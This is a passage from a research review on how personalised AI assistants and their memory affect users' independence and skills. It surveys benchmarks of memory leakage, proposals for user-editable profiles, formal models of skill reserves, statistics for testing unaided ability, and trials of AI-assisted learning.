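The personal story is weaker evidence. Cheng and Song can't rule out a hypomanic episode, because the author has a diagnosis of bipolar I disorder and had gone without sleep to finish System A, although they had been well for five years. Cheng and Song argue that System B worked under the same conditions. But by then the author had just been through a frightening few days and knew what to look out for, and the first recorded productive use of System B was help with an email. The author may have been safer with System B for reasons unrelated to its design.

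Broader tests do show that models use stored memories where they don't belong. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models short lists of memories about invented users, followed by a question. In half of the 400 test cases for harmful effects, the memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life, and they distorted the median model's answer 53% of the time. In the other half, the memories contained beliefs or traits that should not have affected a factual answer, and the median failure rate was 97%. Pulipaka and colleagues had searched for cases that made models fail, so these rates show that the failures are easy to provoke but not how common they are in everyday use.

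Sorting a model's memories by topic helps a little. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, ran seven models on the same test with the memories sorted under headings such as health and finance. Their best version reduced leakage between parts of a user's life by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and the models used helpful memories slightly more reliably. It barely affected sycophancy. Leaving out all memories that didn't closely match the question reduced leakage much more, from 56.2% to 24.4%, but the models then failed to use helpful memories properly in 71.3% of cases, up from 23.3%.

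In a session without memory, users have to supply the useful background themselves, so it makes sense to use such sessions selectively. The charity worker could keep memory on for drafting and use a blank session to think about what the charity should emphasise, where a stored preference for the youth project would do the most damage. A blank session still reflects the model's general leanings.

Cheng and Song distinguish protective design, which helps people who don't want to lose control, from restrictive design, which tries to stop people who choose to. System A's author described the risk accurately at the time but carried on, and Cheng and Song doubt that any architecture can prevent that. However, preference inversion blurs their distinction, because a person's choice to continue may result from dependence.

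### A profile the user can read and take away

Users also need access to what the system has stored about them. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes that users be able to inspect, correct, pause or reset what a system has learned, and move its memories of them to other devices and providers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that the system should store preferences in a form people can reason about. For example, it could store the phrase "puts youth work first" instead of a list of a thousand numbers.

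Organizm, a prototype built by Talebirad and colleagues, keeps daily logs, project notes and summaries as ordinary files that the user can open and edit. The software reads a short index of each folder's contents first and opens the details only when a task needs them. When the user noticed that a budget left out a regular expense, they corrected it, and later plans used the correction. The evidence is one author's account of use from January to June 2026. It covers building up a store of information, but not leaving the software and taking that store along.

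Deleting information is harder than correcting it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) points out that a deleted detail can remain in chatbot replies that drew on it. In one example, the two messages that revealed a user's location were deleted, but a reader could still work out the location from later messages. Talebirad and colleagues therefore want deletion to cover summaries, backups, synchronised copies and queued actions.

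An exportable profile keeps people from being tied to one company but not from needing an AI system, because a file that another assistant can read may be of little use to a person with a deadline. The charity worker still needs an ordinary address book and a printable list of what the charity has promised each funder. Someone has to keep these files up to date, and anyone who stores them on their own computer also has to keep them secure.

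### Limits on what the system infers

Talebirad and colleagues propose separating permission to collect data from permission to draw conclusions from it. Someone who shares their sleep records may not expect the system to infer an illness. The system would need approval for each type of inference, and would show the user what it had concluded and kept.

Some inferences are much safer than others. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* would allow a system to adapt tone, length and format, but wants safeguards for value-laden or emotional subjects and the same factual accuracy for everyone. It also recommends that a system ask when it is unsure of a preference. The charity worker's assistant could then learn that the worker likes short sentences, but would have to ask whether they left the youth project at the top on purpose. Talebirad and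 colleagues give another reason to ask: a system that treats predicted behaviour as a goal may reinforce habits the user wants to change.

Users must answer more questions, and if they close off a data source altogether, the assistant can't match their circumstances as closely. Nobody has tested whether limits of this kind help people keep their own priorities.

### A working manual route

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on AI agents and the law, proposes that agents controlling physical equipment have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use to stop the machine safely, without a password or technical knowledge. It also looks at existing rules on emergencies and recovery, and finds that none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. The EU AI Act says only that robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, which "may" include backup plans.

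The charity worker could easily stop using the AI but would find it hard to carry on the work without it. A manual route would add a report template and the current figures to the charity's files of past reports and promises. People would also have to use this route, because a template nobody has opened for two years may include sections the funders no longer want. The charity worker could test it by producing one real report this way.

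### The charity worker's assistant, rebuilt

Some of these safeguards can be tested sooner than others. An hour with the assistant off would show whether the charity worker can find the grant officers' names. It would take months or years to find out whether writing the first page themselves maintains the worker's skill. The shared files should therefore come first. They also take little work to set up, and their benefit doesn't depend on any theory of skill.

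The files also improve the other safeguards. With the figures and promises to hand, the charity worker can use an unaided attempt to decide what to tell the funder.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much time this would take. Suppose the charity worker produces 20 reports a year. Writing them all unaided, at two eight-hour days each, would take 320 hours, whereas correcting the assistant's drafts takes 20. Now suppose they write two reports unaided (32 hours), spend 45 minutes on the first page of each of the other 18 before seeing a draft (13.5 hours), correct those drafts (18 hours), and spend three hours a year updating the files. The total is 66.5 hours, so they would give up about 15% of the time the assistant saves them, which many employers might accept. But the proposals don't establish that two reports and 18 first pages are enough practice to keep the skill, or that half as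 much would be too little.

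## Formal models: how much unaided ability to keep and how to measure it

To find out whether the charity worker's rebuilt routine gives them enough practice, the charity would have to decide how well the worker must perform unaided, and then test whether they still can. Researchers published several mathematical models of this problem in 2026. The models rely heavily on assumed numbers, but they show what the charity would need to measure. The charity could then use ordinary statistics to work out how much testing that would take.

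### Four measures of a person and an AI system

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose four measures based on three scores: the person's alone (Q_H), the AI system's alone (Q_A), and the two together (Q_HA). Suppose the task is to find wrong figures in draft reports. The charity worker finds 70% of them alone, the assistant finds 80% alone, and together they find 88%. Six months later, the worker finds only 64% alone. These invented scores give the following results:

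| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification index | (Q_HA − max(Q_H, Q_A)) / max(Q_H, Q_A) | (0.88 − 0.80) / 0.80 = 0.10 |
| Dependency ratio | Q_A / Q_HA | 0.80 / 0.88 ≈ 0.91 |
| Human reliance index | 1 − dependency ratio | ≈ 0.09 |
| Cognitive drift rate | change in Q_H / time between tests | (0.64 − 0.70) / 6 = −0.01 a month |

The worker and assistant together do 10% better than the assistant alone, but the worker's unaided score falls by a percentage point a month. Di Santi and Florida think designers should aim for the best joint performance that keeps drift, the change in the worker's unaided performance over time, at zero or above.

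The dependency ratio is less informative than its name suggests. Whenever the AI system is better than the person, the ratio equals 1 / (1 + amplification index), so the first three measures all contain the same information. The ratio also leaves out the person's own score, so it would stay at 0.91 if the worker could find only 30% of the errors alone but the pair still found 88%.

Di Santi and Florida call a ratio of 0.5 to 0.8 "balanced collaboration" and one of 0.8 to 1.0 "AI-dominated". They describe these thresholds as heuristic, but with a good enough AI system, no division of the work could count as balanced. If the assistant alone finds more than 80% of the errors, the ratio will be above 0.8 even if the pair finds every error. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a more direct measure of reliance. It estimates the steps a person would have taken without AI and calculates the share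 of them that the tool saved. This would measure how much of the work the charity worker hands over to the tool, but not whether they could still do that work without it.

Drift is the most useful of the four measures because it comes from tests with the AI switched off. But it can mislead, as a simulation by Di Santi and Florida shows. Its 1,000 workers had six skills each and used AI always, never or some of the time. They learned almost 50 times faster from tasks they did alone, and using AI eroded their skills. Among those who used AI some of the time, retained skill settled at 0.33 under the fastest decay tested, compared with 1.00 under no decay. Yet measured drift was almost zero in both cases, because the skills had stopped falling by the end of the run. A charity that first tested its worker two years after buying the assistant might likewise find no drift and miss a large loss,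 so the first test has to take place before the worker starts using the assistant.

The simulation's main result concerns joint performance. With partial AI use and moderate decay, the amplification index was −0.0276, so people and AI together did slightly worse than the AI alone. Removing skill decay altogether raised it only to −0.0207. This follows from how Di Santi and Florida set up the simulation. A simulated worker who uses the AI simply produces work of the AI's quality, so the overall score is an average of the person's and the AI's, and an average can't exceed the better of the two. When they added a term that let human skill improve the assisted work,

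Q_HA = Q_A + αQ_HQ_A,

the pair outperformed both in 556 of 1,215 runs. So the simulation is not evidence that real people gain nothing by keeping their skills. It does illustrate that keeping a skill and using it are separate matters. The charity worker could remain an excellent writer and still add nothing to a draft they approve unread.

### What would have happened without the assistant

Even with a test from before the assistant arrived, drift doesn't show what caused a change, since this year's reports may simply be more complicated. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a "skilling effect" that deals with this, a more exact version of Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues' quantity R. It compares people's unaided decisions after a period of assistance with the decisions the same people would have made at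 that point if they had never had any:

λₜ = average of [Yₜ(assisted before t, unaided at t) − Yₜ(never assisted)],

where Yₜ is the outcome of the decision at time t. As with R, a negative value suggests deskilling. If similar workers who never had the assistant would now find 73% of the errors, the effect is 0.64 − 0.73 = −0.09. If they too would find only 64%, it is zero. Drift is −0.01 a month in both cases. The test must still supply the names and figures that the assistant normally provides.

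Wang and Baiocchi designed a trial called a stepped double wedge to estimate this effect. It randomly assigns some people to have assistance throughout, some never to have it, some to start at different times, and some to lose it at different times. To estimate the skilling effect in month six, researchers compare the people who lose assistance that month with those who have not yet had any. The more common design, which randomises each decision separately, can't isolate the effect without further assumptions, because nearly everyone soon has a mixture of assisted and unassisted experience. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use.

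Their framework assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial and doesn't adapt to its user, whereas a personalised assistant changes as it adapts. Researchers could still estimate the average effect of giving people such an assistant, but to find out whether personalisation itself caused a loss of unaided ability, they would need another group using the same assistant with its memory off.

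AI companies' usage records can't fill this gap. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes the quality of the immediate output, Y, from the change in unaided ability,

ΔK = K₁ − K₀,

where K₀ and K₁ are unaided ability before and after a period of use. Usage records cover millions of conversations and reveal something about Y but nothing about ΔK. Controlled experiments can measure ΔK, but the ones Fan reviews mostly had about a thousand participants at most. Fan calls this the stock–formation gap, because the large datasets mainly show people using a stock of existing expertise, while the experiments mainly study people who are still forming theirs.

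Fan wants researchers to link people's AI usage, with their consent, to their results on delayed, unaided tests. The tests must match the assisted work and also include unfamiliar problems. Fan reanalysed data on 181 university students who scored higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the comparison could not show what AI had contributed.

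### How much skill to hold in reserve

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, start from what people must be able to do when an automated checker fails. In their model, an organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for, weighing the cost against the harm from errors that its reviewers miss. The reviewers' chance of detecting an error depends on the total evidence available to them:

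d′² = 0.25 + K + G

detection rate = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

Here d′ measures how well reviewers can tell errors from correct work, 0.25 is what people manage without special training, K is their trained skill, and G is what the checker adds. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5%. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill organisations with different checkers would keep:

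| | Weaker checker | Better checker |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's contribution, G | 2.25 | 16 |
| Skill the organisation keeps, K | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Detection while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Detection when an outage starts | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Detection after ten periods of outage | 77.8% | 71.5% |

With the better checker, d′² is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, which gives a detection rate of 99.3%. An outage removes the 16, leaving 0.73 and a detection rate of 21.5%.

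The organisation lets skill decline because extra evidence has diminishing returns. When the checker already finds almost every error, a more skilled reviewer prevents few additional ones, so practice is no longer worthwhile on ordinary days. This happens even though the organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from errors.

It may also be the right decision. Over a long period that includes outages, the organisation with the better checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weaker checker. During outages alone, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. The better checker is therefore the worse choice only if errors during an outage are especially harmful. In that case, the organisation could require its reviewers to be able to detect at least 50% of errors at all times, which would add about 15% to its costs. It could also allow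 a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% during an outage, which raises initial detection from 21.5% to 50.6% but means reviewers hold up four times as much good work.

Gan and Gan chose these numbers for illustration, and their result depends on human skill and the checker being substitutes while both are working. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose workers matter mainly when the AI fails. They separate how good the AI is when it works from how often it works. A more reliable AI makes a fallback less necessary, but they assume that people learn best from a system that occasionally fails. The firm may therefore involve its workers most when reliability is intermediate. Gan and Gan's model better describes a charity worker who reads every draft carefully, while Singh and colleagues' better describes one who steps in only during an outage.

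An organisation that has set a standard also needs a margin above it, because skill fades while people wait for help. Suppose reviewers need a skill level of 1, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after an outage begins. They must make four decisions with the skill they already have. Someone who starts at 1 meets the standard only for the first, since their skill then falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Someone who starts at K has 0.9³K left for the fourth decision, so

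0.9³K ≥ 1, which gives K ≥ 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.372.

In general, the reserve is the required skill divided by q^(L−1), where q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before training helps. The reserve can be smaller if working through the outage gives people useful practice, or if trained colleagues arrive sooner.

Skill here is measured in units of d′², so multiplying it by 1.372 does not raise the test score by 37%. In Gan and Gan's illustration, reviewers need a K of about 2.46 to find 50% of errors unaided. Multiplying that by 1.372 gives 3.37, which corresponds to finding about 60%. So reviewers who must still find half the errors at the fourth decision need to find about 60% at the first.

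None of this shows how much practice maintains a given level of skill. Park, Kim and Han (2026) offer a figure in *The enrichment paradox*. In their simulation, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more capability than having no such rule. For the charity worker, that would mean writing four reports a year unaided instead of two. But Park and colleagues estimated how fast people forget by fitting one rate to one result in each of four fields. They acknowledge that this leaves zero degrees of freedom, which means the fit could not have failed and so doesn't test the model.

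They also predict that human capability collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert performance. By their conversion from benchmark scores, GPT-4 passed that point in March 2023. No obvious collapse has followed, but this doesn't refute the prediction, which concerns the long run. Their main supporting evidence is a fit between school mathematics scores in 15 countries and the spread of the internet, but much else changed over the same two decades. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) proves that more AI assistance lowers long-run skill, but its model assumes that assistance replaces effort. The charity would do better to choose a practice schedule, test the worker, and adjust the schedule based on the results.

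### Why one person's score is so noisy

Suppose the worker's true ability to find errors falls from 80% to 74%. The size of the fall is realistic, since Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors' unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points. The charity wants a test that would detect such a fall 80% of the time (its power) and report a change only 5% of the time when there was none (its significance level). The number of items needed on each occasion is approximately

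n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 0.06² ≈ 770.

The items must be independent, so ten figures that the assistant copied from the same outdated spreadsheet hardly count as ten. Even if the charity looked only for a decline, it would still need about 600 items, which is more errors than any small charity has to find.

The number needed rises steeply as the change gets smaller, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* used the same significance level and power but planned for a 17-point difference, and needed only 120 patients in each group. Short tests are therefore useful for detecting a collapse in ability but nearly useless for detecting a slow decline. A 20-item test would detect a fall from 80% to 40% about 80% of the time, but the worker's six-point fall only about 7% of the time.

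Professionals with far more cases have the same difficulty. *Correlation between adenoma detection rate and other quality indicators*, a study of how often doctors find precancerous growths, recommends at least 300 consecutive colonoscopies to measure one doctor's rate properly, but only three doctors in the study had done that many.

Planted errors can supply more test items than ordinary work does. A colleague could put last year's attendance figure into one draft and a wrong grant total into another. Gan and Gan recommend also including correct cases, since someone who marks every figure as wrong will find all the errors. They calculate that even a test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases can't detect the skill lost in a single period, though it can distinguish reviewers who find half the errors from those who find 90%.

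### How often to test, whom to pool and where to set the pass mark

Testing more often doesn't help much if each test is small. With 100 items per test, the charity worker's measured drift of −0.01 a month has a standard error of 0.011, so it could easily be due to chance. If the charity tested again after only one month, the standard error would be about 0.065 a month, because the same noise would be divided by one month instead of six.

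Waiting too long to test is also risky. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) fitted a curve to a meta-analysis of 53 studies of people who had stopped using a skill. On that curve, half of the eventual loss of a cognitive skill occurs within about 48 days, and about 93% within six months. For physical skills, half occurs within 106 days. The charity worker still corrects drafts, so their skills probably fade more slowly, but an annual test could easily come after most of the loss. A first check after two or three months seems sensible, even if it can reveal only a large fall.

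Later results can then be added to a running score, as surgeons do with a CUSUM chart, which they update after every case. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, warn that combining results into periodic totals can delay detection of a decline, and recommend such a chart instead. For a rise in the error rate from 20% to 26%, each mistake adds 0.26 to the score and each correct answer subtracts 0.08, though the score never goes below zero. The chart signals when the score reaches a chosen limit. With a limit of 3, a standard approximation gives an average delay of about 200 items after the fall and a false alarm about every 2,000 items. A lower limit shortens the delay but makes false alarms more frequent. This method needs fewer items than comparing two large tests, partly because it treats the original 80% accuracy as known, but a worker who answered 50 items a year would still take about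 four years to trigger the signal.

Another way to get enough items is to pool them across people. If 40 employees each answered 20 items before and after, the total of 800 would be about enough to detect a six-point fall in their average, provided they all declined by similar amounts. If the declines vary widely, adding people helps more than adding items. *Power contours* (2019) shows this trade-off in a card-choosing task, where going from 5 to 40 trials per person reduced the number of people needed from 400 to 200. Beyond a certain point, more trials per person add almost nothing. Studies that compare separate groups need even more people. Fan suggests planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and even a simple two-group study would need about 390 people per group to detect the larger effect and 1,570 to detect the smaller.

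A pooled average can also hide the people who most need help. If 10 of the 40 employees lost 24 points and the others lost nothing, the average would fall by the same six points. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* uses a statistical model that jointly estimates changes for individuals and the whole group. Such models usually pull extreme results towards the group's average, which reduces the effect of luck but may also understate a large loss that is real. Personalisation makes pooling harder, because each person's assistant has taken over different parts of the job. The charity has only two people to test, so it would probably have to share a set of planted errors with similar charities.

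Pass marks have to allow for this noise. A rule that drift must not be negative would fail about half of the people whose ability hadn't changed. It is better to base the pass mark on what the work requires. Suppose the charity worker must find 50% of errors throughout an outage. With the reserve calculated above, they need a true rate of about 60% when the outage starts. On a test with 100 planted errors, they would have to find about 68 for the charity to be 95% confident that their true rate was at least 60%. If they found 60, the charity should test them again before deciding that they need retraining.

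## Experiments that take the assistant away

Researchers test whether using AI lowers unaided performance by randomly assigning people to practise a task with or without AI, then giving everyone the same test without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before practice starts, so a gap in test results that is too large to be due to chance must come from how people practised. The gap is an estimate of R, the effect of past AI use on unaided performance.

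The estimated effect of AI depends on what the control group had instead. Some researchers gave the control group textbooks, some gave it a search engine, and some gave it no help. AI will usually look better when compared with a weaker alternative.

These experiments also depend on the controls not using AI, which is hard to enforce online. In a pilot for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Controls who practise with AI make the two groups more alike, so the measured effect will tend to be too small.

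### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. Its four 90-minute sessions, held in autumn 2023, covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised on their own and sat a closed-book exam in which every problem resembled one from practice. Practice and exam scores both counted towards the students' grades, so they had a reason to try.

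The school had placed most students in classes at random, and Bastani and colleagues gave each class one of three kinds of help during practice. Some had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had an open chat with GPT-4. The rest had a guarded tutor, which used GPT-4 too, but with correct solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers, and with instructions to give hints and never the whole answer. After adjustment for earlier grades and other differences, the average scores out of 100 were:

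| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Open chat | 42 | 27 |
| Guarded tutor | 65 | 32 |

Open chat raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about five points. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its estimated effect on exam scores was close to zero, at −0.4 points. The margin of error was about 2.5 points, so the tutor may still have done half as much harm as open chat.

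The trial also shows that R can differ widely from D, the gap between someone's work with AI and their work without it. If the practice and exam problems were equally hard, D was about 33 points for the guarded tutor and 15 for open chat. R was close to zero for the guarded tutor and about −5 for open chat. A school that chose the tool with the smaller drop in scores after the laptops were taken away would have rejected the guarded tutor, even though it did less harm.

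### Copied answers and missing errors

The open chat answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, so it might have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods. Bastani and colleagues checked this by pairing each exam problem with the practice problem it resembled. Where the model's reasoning tended to be wrong, students did worse on the practice problem, but there was no detectable effect on the matching exam problem. Students also didn't correct the model's arithmetic errors, which they should have been able to catch. Both findings are consistent with students copying answers, as is the message they sent most often, "What is the answer?"

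Shen and Tamkin's main trial suggests what people miss when they copy. It involved 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, and none had used Trio, a Python library that lets a program run several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small coding exercises with it. All of them could read instructions and search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

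According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. While working, the typical member of the AI group ran into one error and the typical control ran into three. More of the controls' errors also came from misunderstanding Trio itself. Fixing those requires working out how the library handles tasks that are waiting for each other, which the quiz then asked about. Shen and Tamkin think much of the learning came from dealing with such errors. This is a plausible inference, but they didn't experimentally vary how many errors people met. The result is a problem for employers who expect staff to check AI-written code, because checking code requires the skill that suffered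 most. The charity worker's new colleague, who has only corrected finished drafts, has had just as few chances to get a report wrong and find out why.

### Less skill or less persistence

People may also do worse without AI because they give up sooner. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured this in three experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The software had already given the model each problem and its solution, so people could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

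| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group / controls | Skipped: AI group / controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first version was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, a threshold that people with AI could meet without knowing any arithmetic. This removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people with AI, so the remaining controls were probably more able. In the second version, Liu and colleagues based exclusions on three easy problems that everyone attempted before the AI appeared. They also gave the controls a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared when the AI did. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to six but was still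 statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

In the third experiment, people answered questions about pairs of short texts, like those in American college entrance tests. After only five practice questions, the AI group did worse on the final three and skipped more of them.

A skipped problem can't count as solved. In both fraction experiments, the difference in skipping was about half the difference in solving, so up to half of the apparent loss of ability may have been unwillingness to try. Such unwillingness is still a form of dependence, but it might largely disappear when the outcome matters. The charity worker, for example, would be unlikely to skip a report that a grant depended on. Unwillingness is less likely to explain the results from Turkey, where the exam counted towards students' grades.

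Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. People who never struggle may also not learn what they are capable of.

In the fraction experiment, the AI group mostly seems to have missed out on warm-up practice. The results don't show that anyone lost a skill, because these adults had learned fractions years before and a quarter of an hour with a chatbot can't have erased that. In the second version, the final problems were harder on the whole than the easy ones at the start, but the controls scored about the same on both, which suggests that practice had improved their performance. One of the final problems had also appeared during practice, which favoured anyone who had solved it themselves.

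### Asking for answers or for hints

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the controls' 77%. The 12% who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%.

This doesn't prove that hints are harmless, because people chose how to use the assistant, and those choices can distort the comparison. Non-users, for example, did nearly all the practice alone, as the controls did, yet scored 12 points higher than the controls. Most likely they were already better at fractions or more determined, though the three easy problems at the start hadn't revealed it. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

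Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their programmers and sorted the AI users into six styles. The four people who had the AI write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Another four, who kept asking it to check or repair their code, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as the controls. The five people in the other two high-scoring styles had the AI write code but also asked it to explain. With groups this small, one or two strong programmers could change how the styles rank.

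One comparison suggests that effort alone doesn't help. Some people retyped the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it. They were slower but scored no better.

### Six weeks later

In all these trials the test came straight after practice. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited about 45 days before giving a surprise test. The participants were 120 business students at a Brazilian university, who had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT and half were supposed to use no AI. The ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the test questions correctly, and the other group 68.5%.

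The students with ChatGPT also reported studying less, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. Adjusting for study time reduces the gap from 11 points to 6.5. The larger figure is probably more relevant to a teacher deciding whether to allow ChatGPT, because students who have it will study less. But the students with ChatGPT also had about two and a half more hours for other things, which could be worth a lower score if they rarely need the knowledge.

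Barcaui interprets the result as faster forgetting, but there was no test just after the presentations, so the ChatGPT group may have forgotten more or learned less in the first place. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and nobody checked whether the controls had avoided AI. Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered the whole set, so some answers may reflect what students heard from classmates or already knew. The adjustment for study time also needs caution, because the paper gives a test statistic of 4.9 for the difference in hours, while its averages and spreads imply one of about 11. The trial is useful because it is the only one here with a long delay, but it is not strong evidence about the size of the effect.

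### Trials that found no harm, or a benefit

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* reports a logic-puzzle trial in which any harm is much harder to see. The 124 people included in the analysis used clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without help available, then alone again. The "AI" was a simple program that revealed the correct place of one object per request. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points.

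In the last phase, the three groups did not differ detectably in accuracy. People who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those never offered help and 87 for those offered more expensive help. The cheap-help group also improved less on a combined measure of speed and accuracy, though the difference was significant only by a lenient standard. Of the 82 people who could buy help, 33 never did, which may have diluted any effect.

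*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 2024 trial of mathematics help with 274 participants. Those who received help written by ChatGPT showed learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Help written by human tutors produced somewhat smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

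This is compatible with the results from Turkey, because the comparison here was with no help, whereas the Turkish controls had their notes and had just watched a teacher solve examples. AI help can be better than no help and still be worse than a textbook, especially if students use it to get answers.

Other studies found that AI made no lasting difference, for better or worse. Barcaui cites a trial by Sun and colleagues in which programming students with ChatGPT performed about as well as those without it. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wu and colleagues on everyday writing and by Wiles and colleagues on consultants doing data science. In both cases people did better with AI but didn't keep the improvement when they worked alone.

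The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pooled many such studies and found no significant difference between shorter and longer interventions, or between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. These results are relevant to independence only where students took the tests without AI. The lack of a significant difference between subgroups is also weak evidence that there is none.

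### Whether people notice

The Turkish students with open chat did worse on the exam but didn't think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done better than they had. The programmers judged their learning more accurately: on average, the AI group rated their own learning lower than the controls rated theirs, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to the library. Perhaps experienced programmers can tell when they don't understand a library because they know what understanding one is like. If so, employers should trust beginners' reports of their own learning least.

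An employer who looks only at assisted work can make a similar mistake. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* used people's results from the middle phase, when some had help, to predict their results in the last phase, when none did. The predictions were too high by 0.22 correctly placed objects per minute for people who had used the AI, or about 6% of their actual rate, and slightly too low for everyone else. The error is modest, but these people had asked for help only occasionally, whereas the charity worker's assistant writes the entire draft.

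### How large the effects are, and for whom

The tests differ, so the gaps are easiest to compare in standard deviations, which measure them against the ordinary spread of people's scores. The harm was about 0.2 standard deviations for open chat in the Turkish trial and in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. It was between 0.4 and 0.5 in their other two experiments and about 0.7 in the trials by Shen and Tamkin and by Barcaui.

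The two smallest effects come from the two largest comparisons, each with more than 550 people. With 26 people in each group, Shen and Tamkin needed a gap of nearly 0.6 to reach statistical significance, and their last pilot, with 20 people in all, had found a gap of 1.7. Some of the variation may be real, because someone learning a new software library has more to miss than someone revising fractions. Still, 0.2 seems the safer figure to plan with for brief use of an open chatbot. An effect of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 42nd.

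Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who were learning or reviewing something, so it bears on never-skilling. It gives the charity good reason to worry about the new colleague. It is much less relevant to the charity worker who wrote reports unaided for ten years, and studies of experienced doctors and pilots are a better guide there. But experience doesn't protect people when the material is new. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers with seven or more years of experience also scored lower on average if they had AI, as Greengrass's argument about experts facing unfamiliar problems would predict.

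Participants in these trials used an assistant for at most two weeks of preparation or four lessons spread over a term. The harm might build up over years of daily use, or people might learn to use the tools better. In the Turkish trial, students with the guarded tutor sent it more messages as the sessions went on, and more of them offered their own attempts or asked for help with a step.

The tools have also changed. Most of these trials used a chatbot that responds only when asked, and several programmers spent minutes at a time rereading the task and rewording their questions. Shen and Tamkin think this may have helped them learn. They expect agents that carry out a whole task from a single instruction to do more harm, but none of these trials used one.

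These researchers also did not study an assistant that remembered its user. Barcaui had the students use ChatGPT with its memory switched off, and the assistants in the other main trials had information about the task but not about the person. A personalised system could do more harm by making offloading even easier, or less harm if it remembered which steps a person finds hard and withheld the answers to those steps.

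## Experiments on designs meant to preserve ability

In the Turkish trial, the guarded tutor seems to have avoided most of the harm of open chat by giving hints and never whole answers. But research cited in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues) suggests that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them rely on the tool more. Students with another chatbot can also get around the restriction. Researchers have therefore tested designs that leave the answers available but change how people get them. Some then tested people without the AI. Others only observed people using it, which gives evidence about reliance but not about unaided performance.

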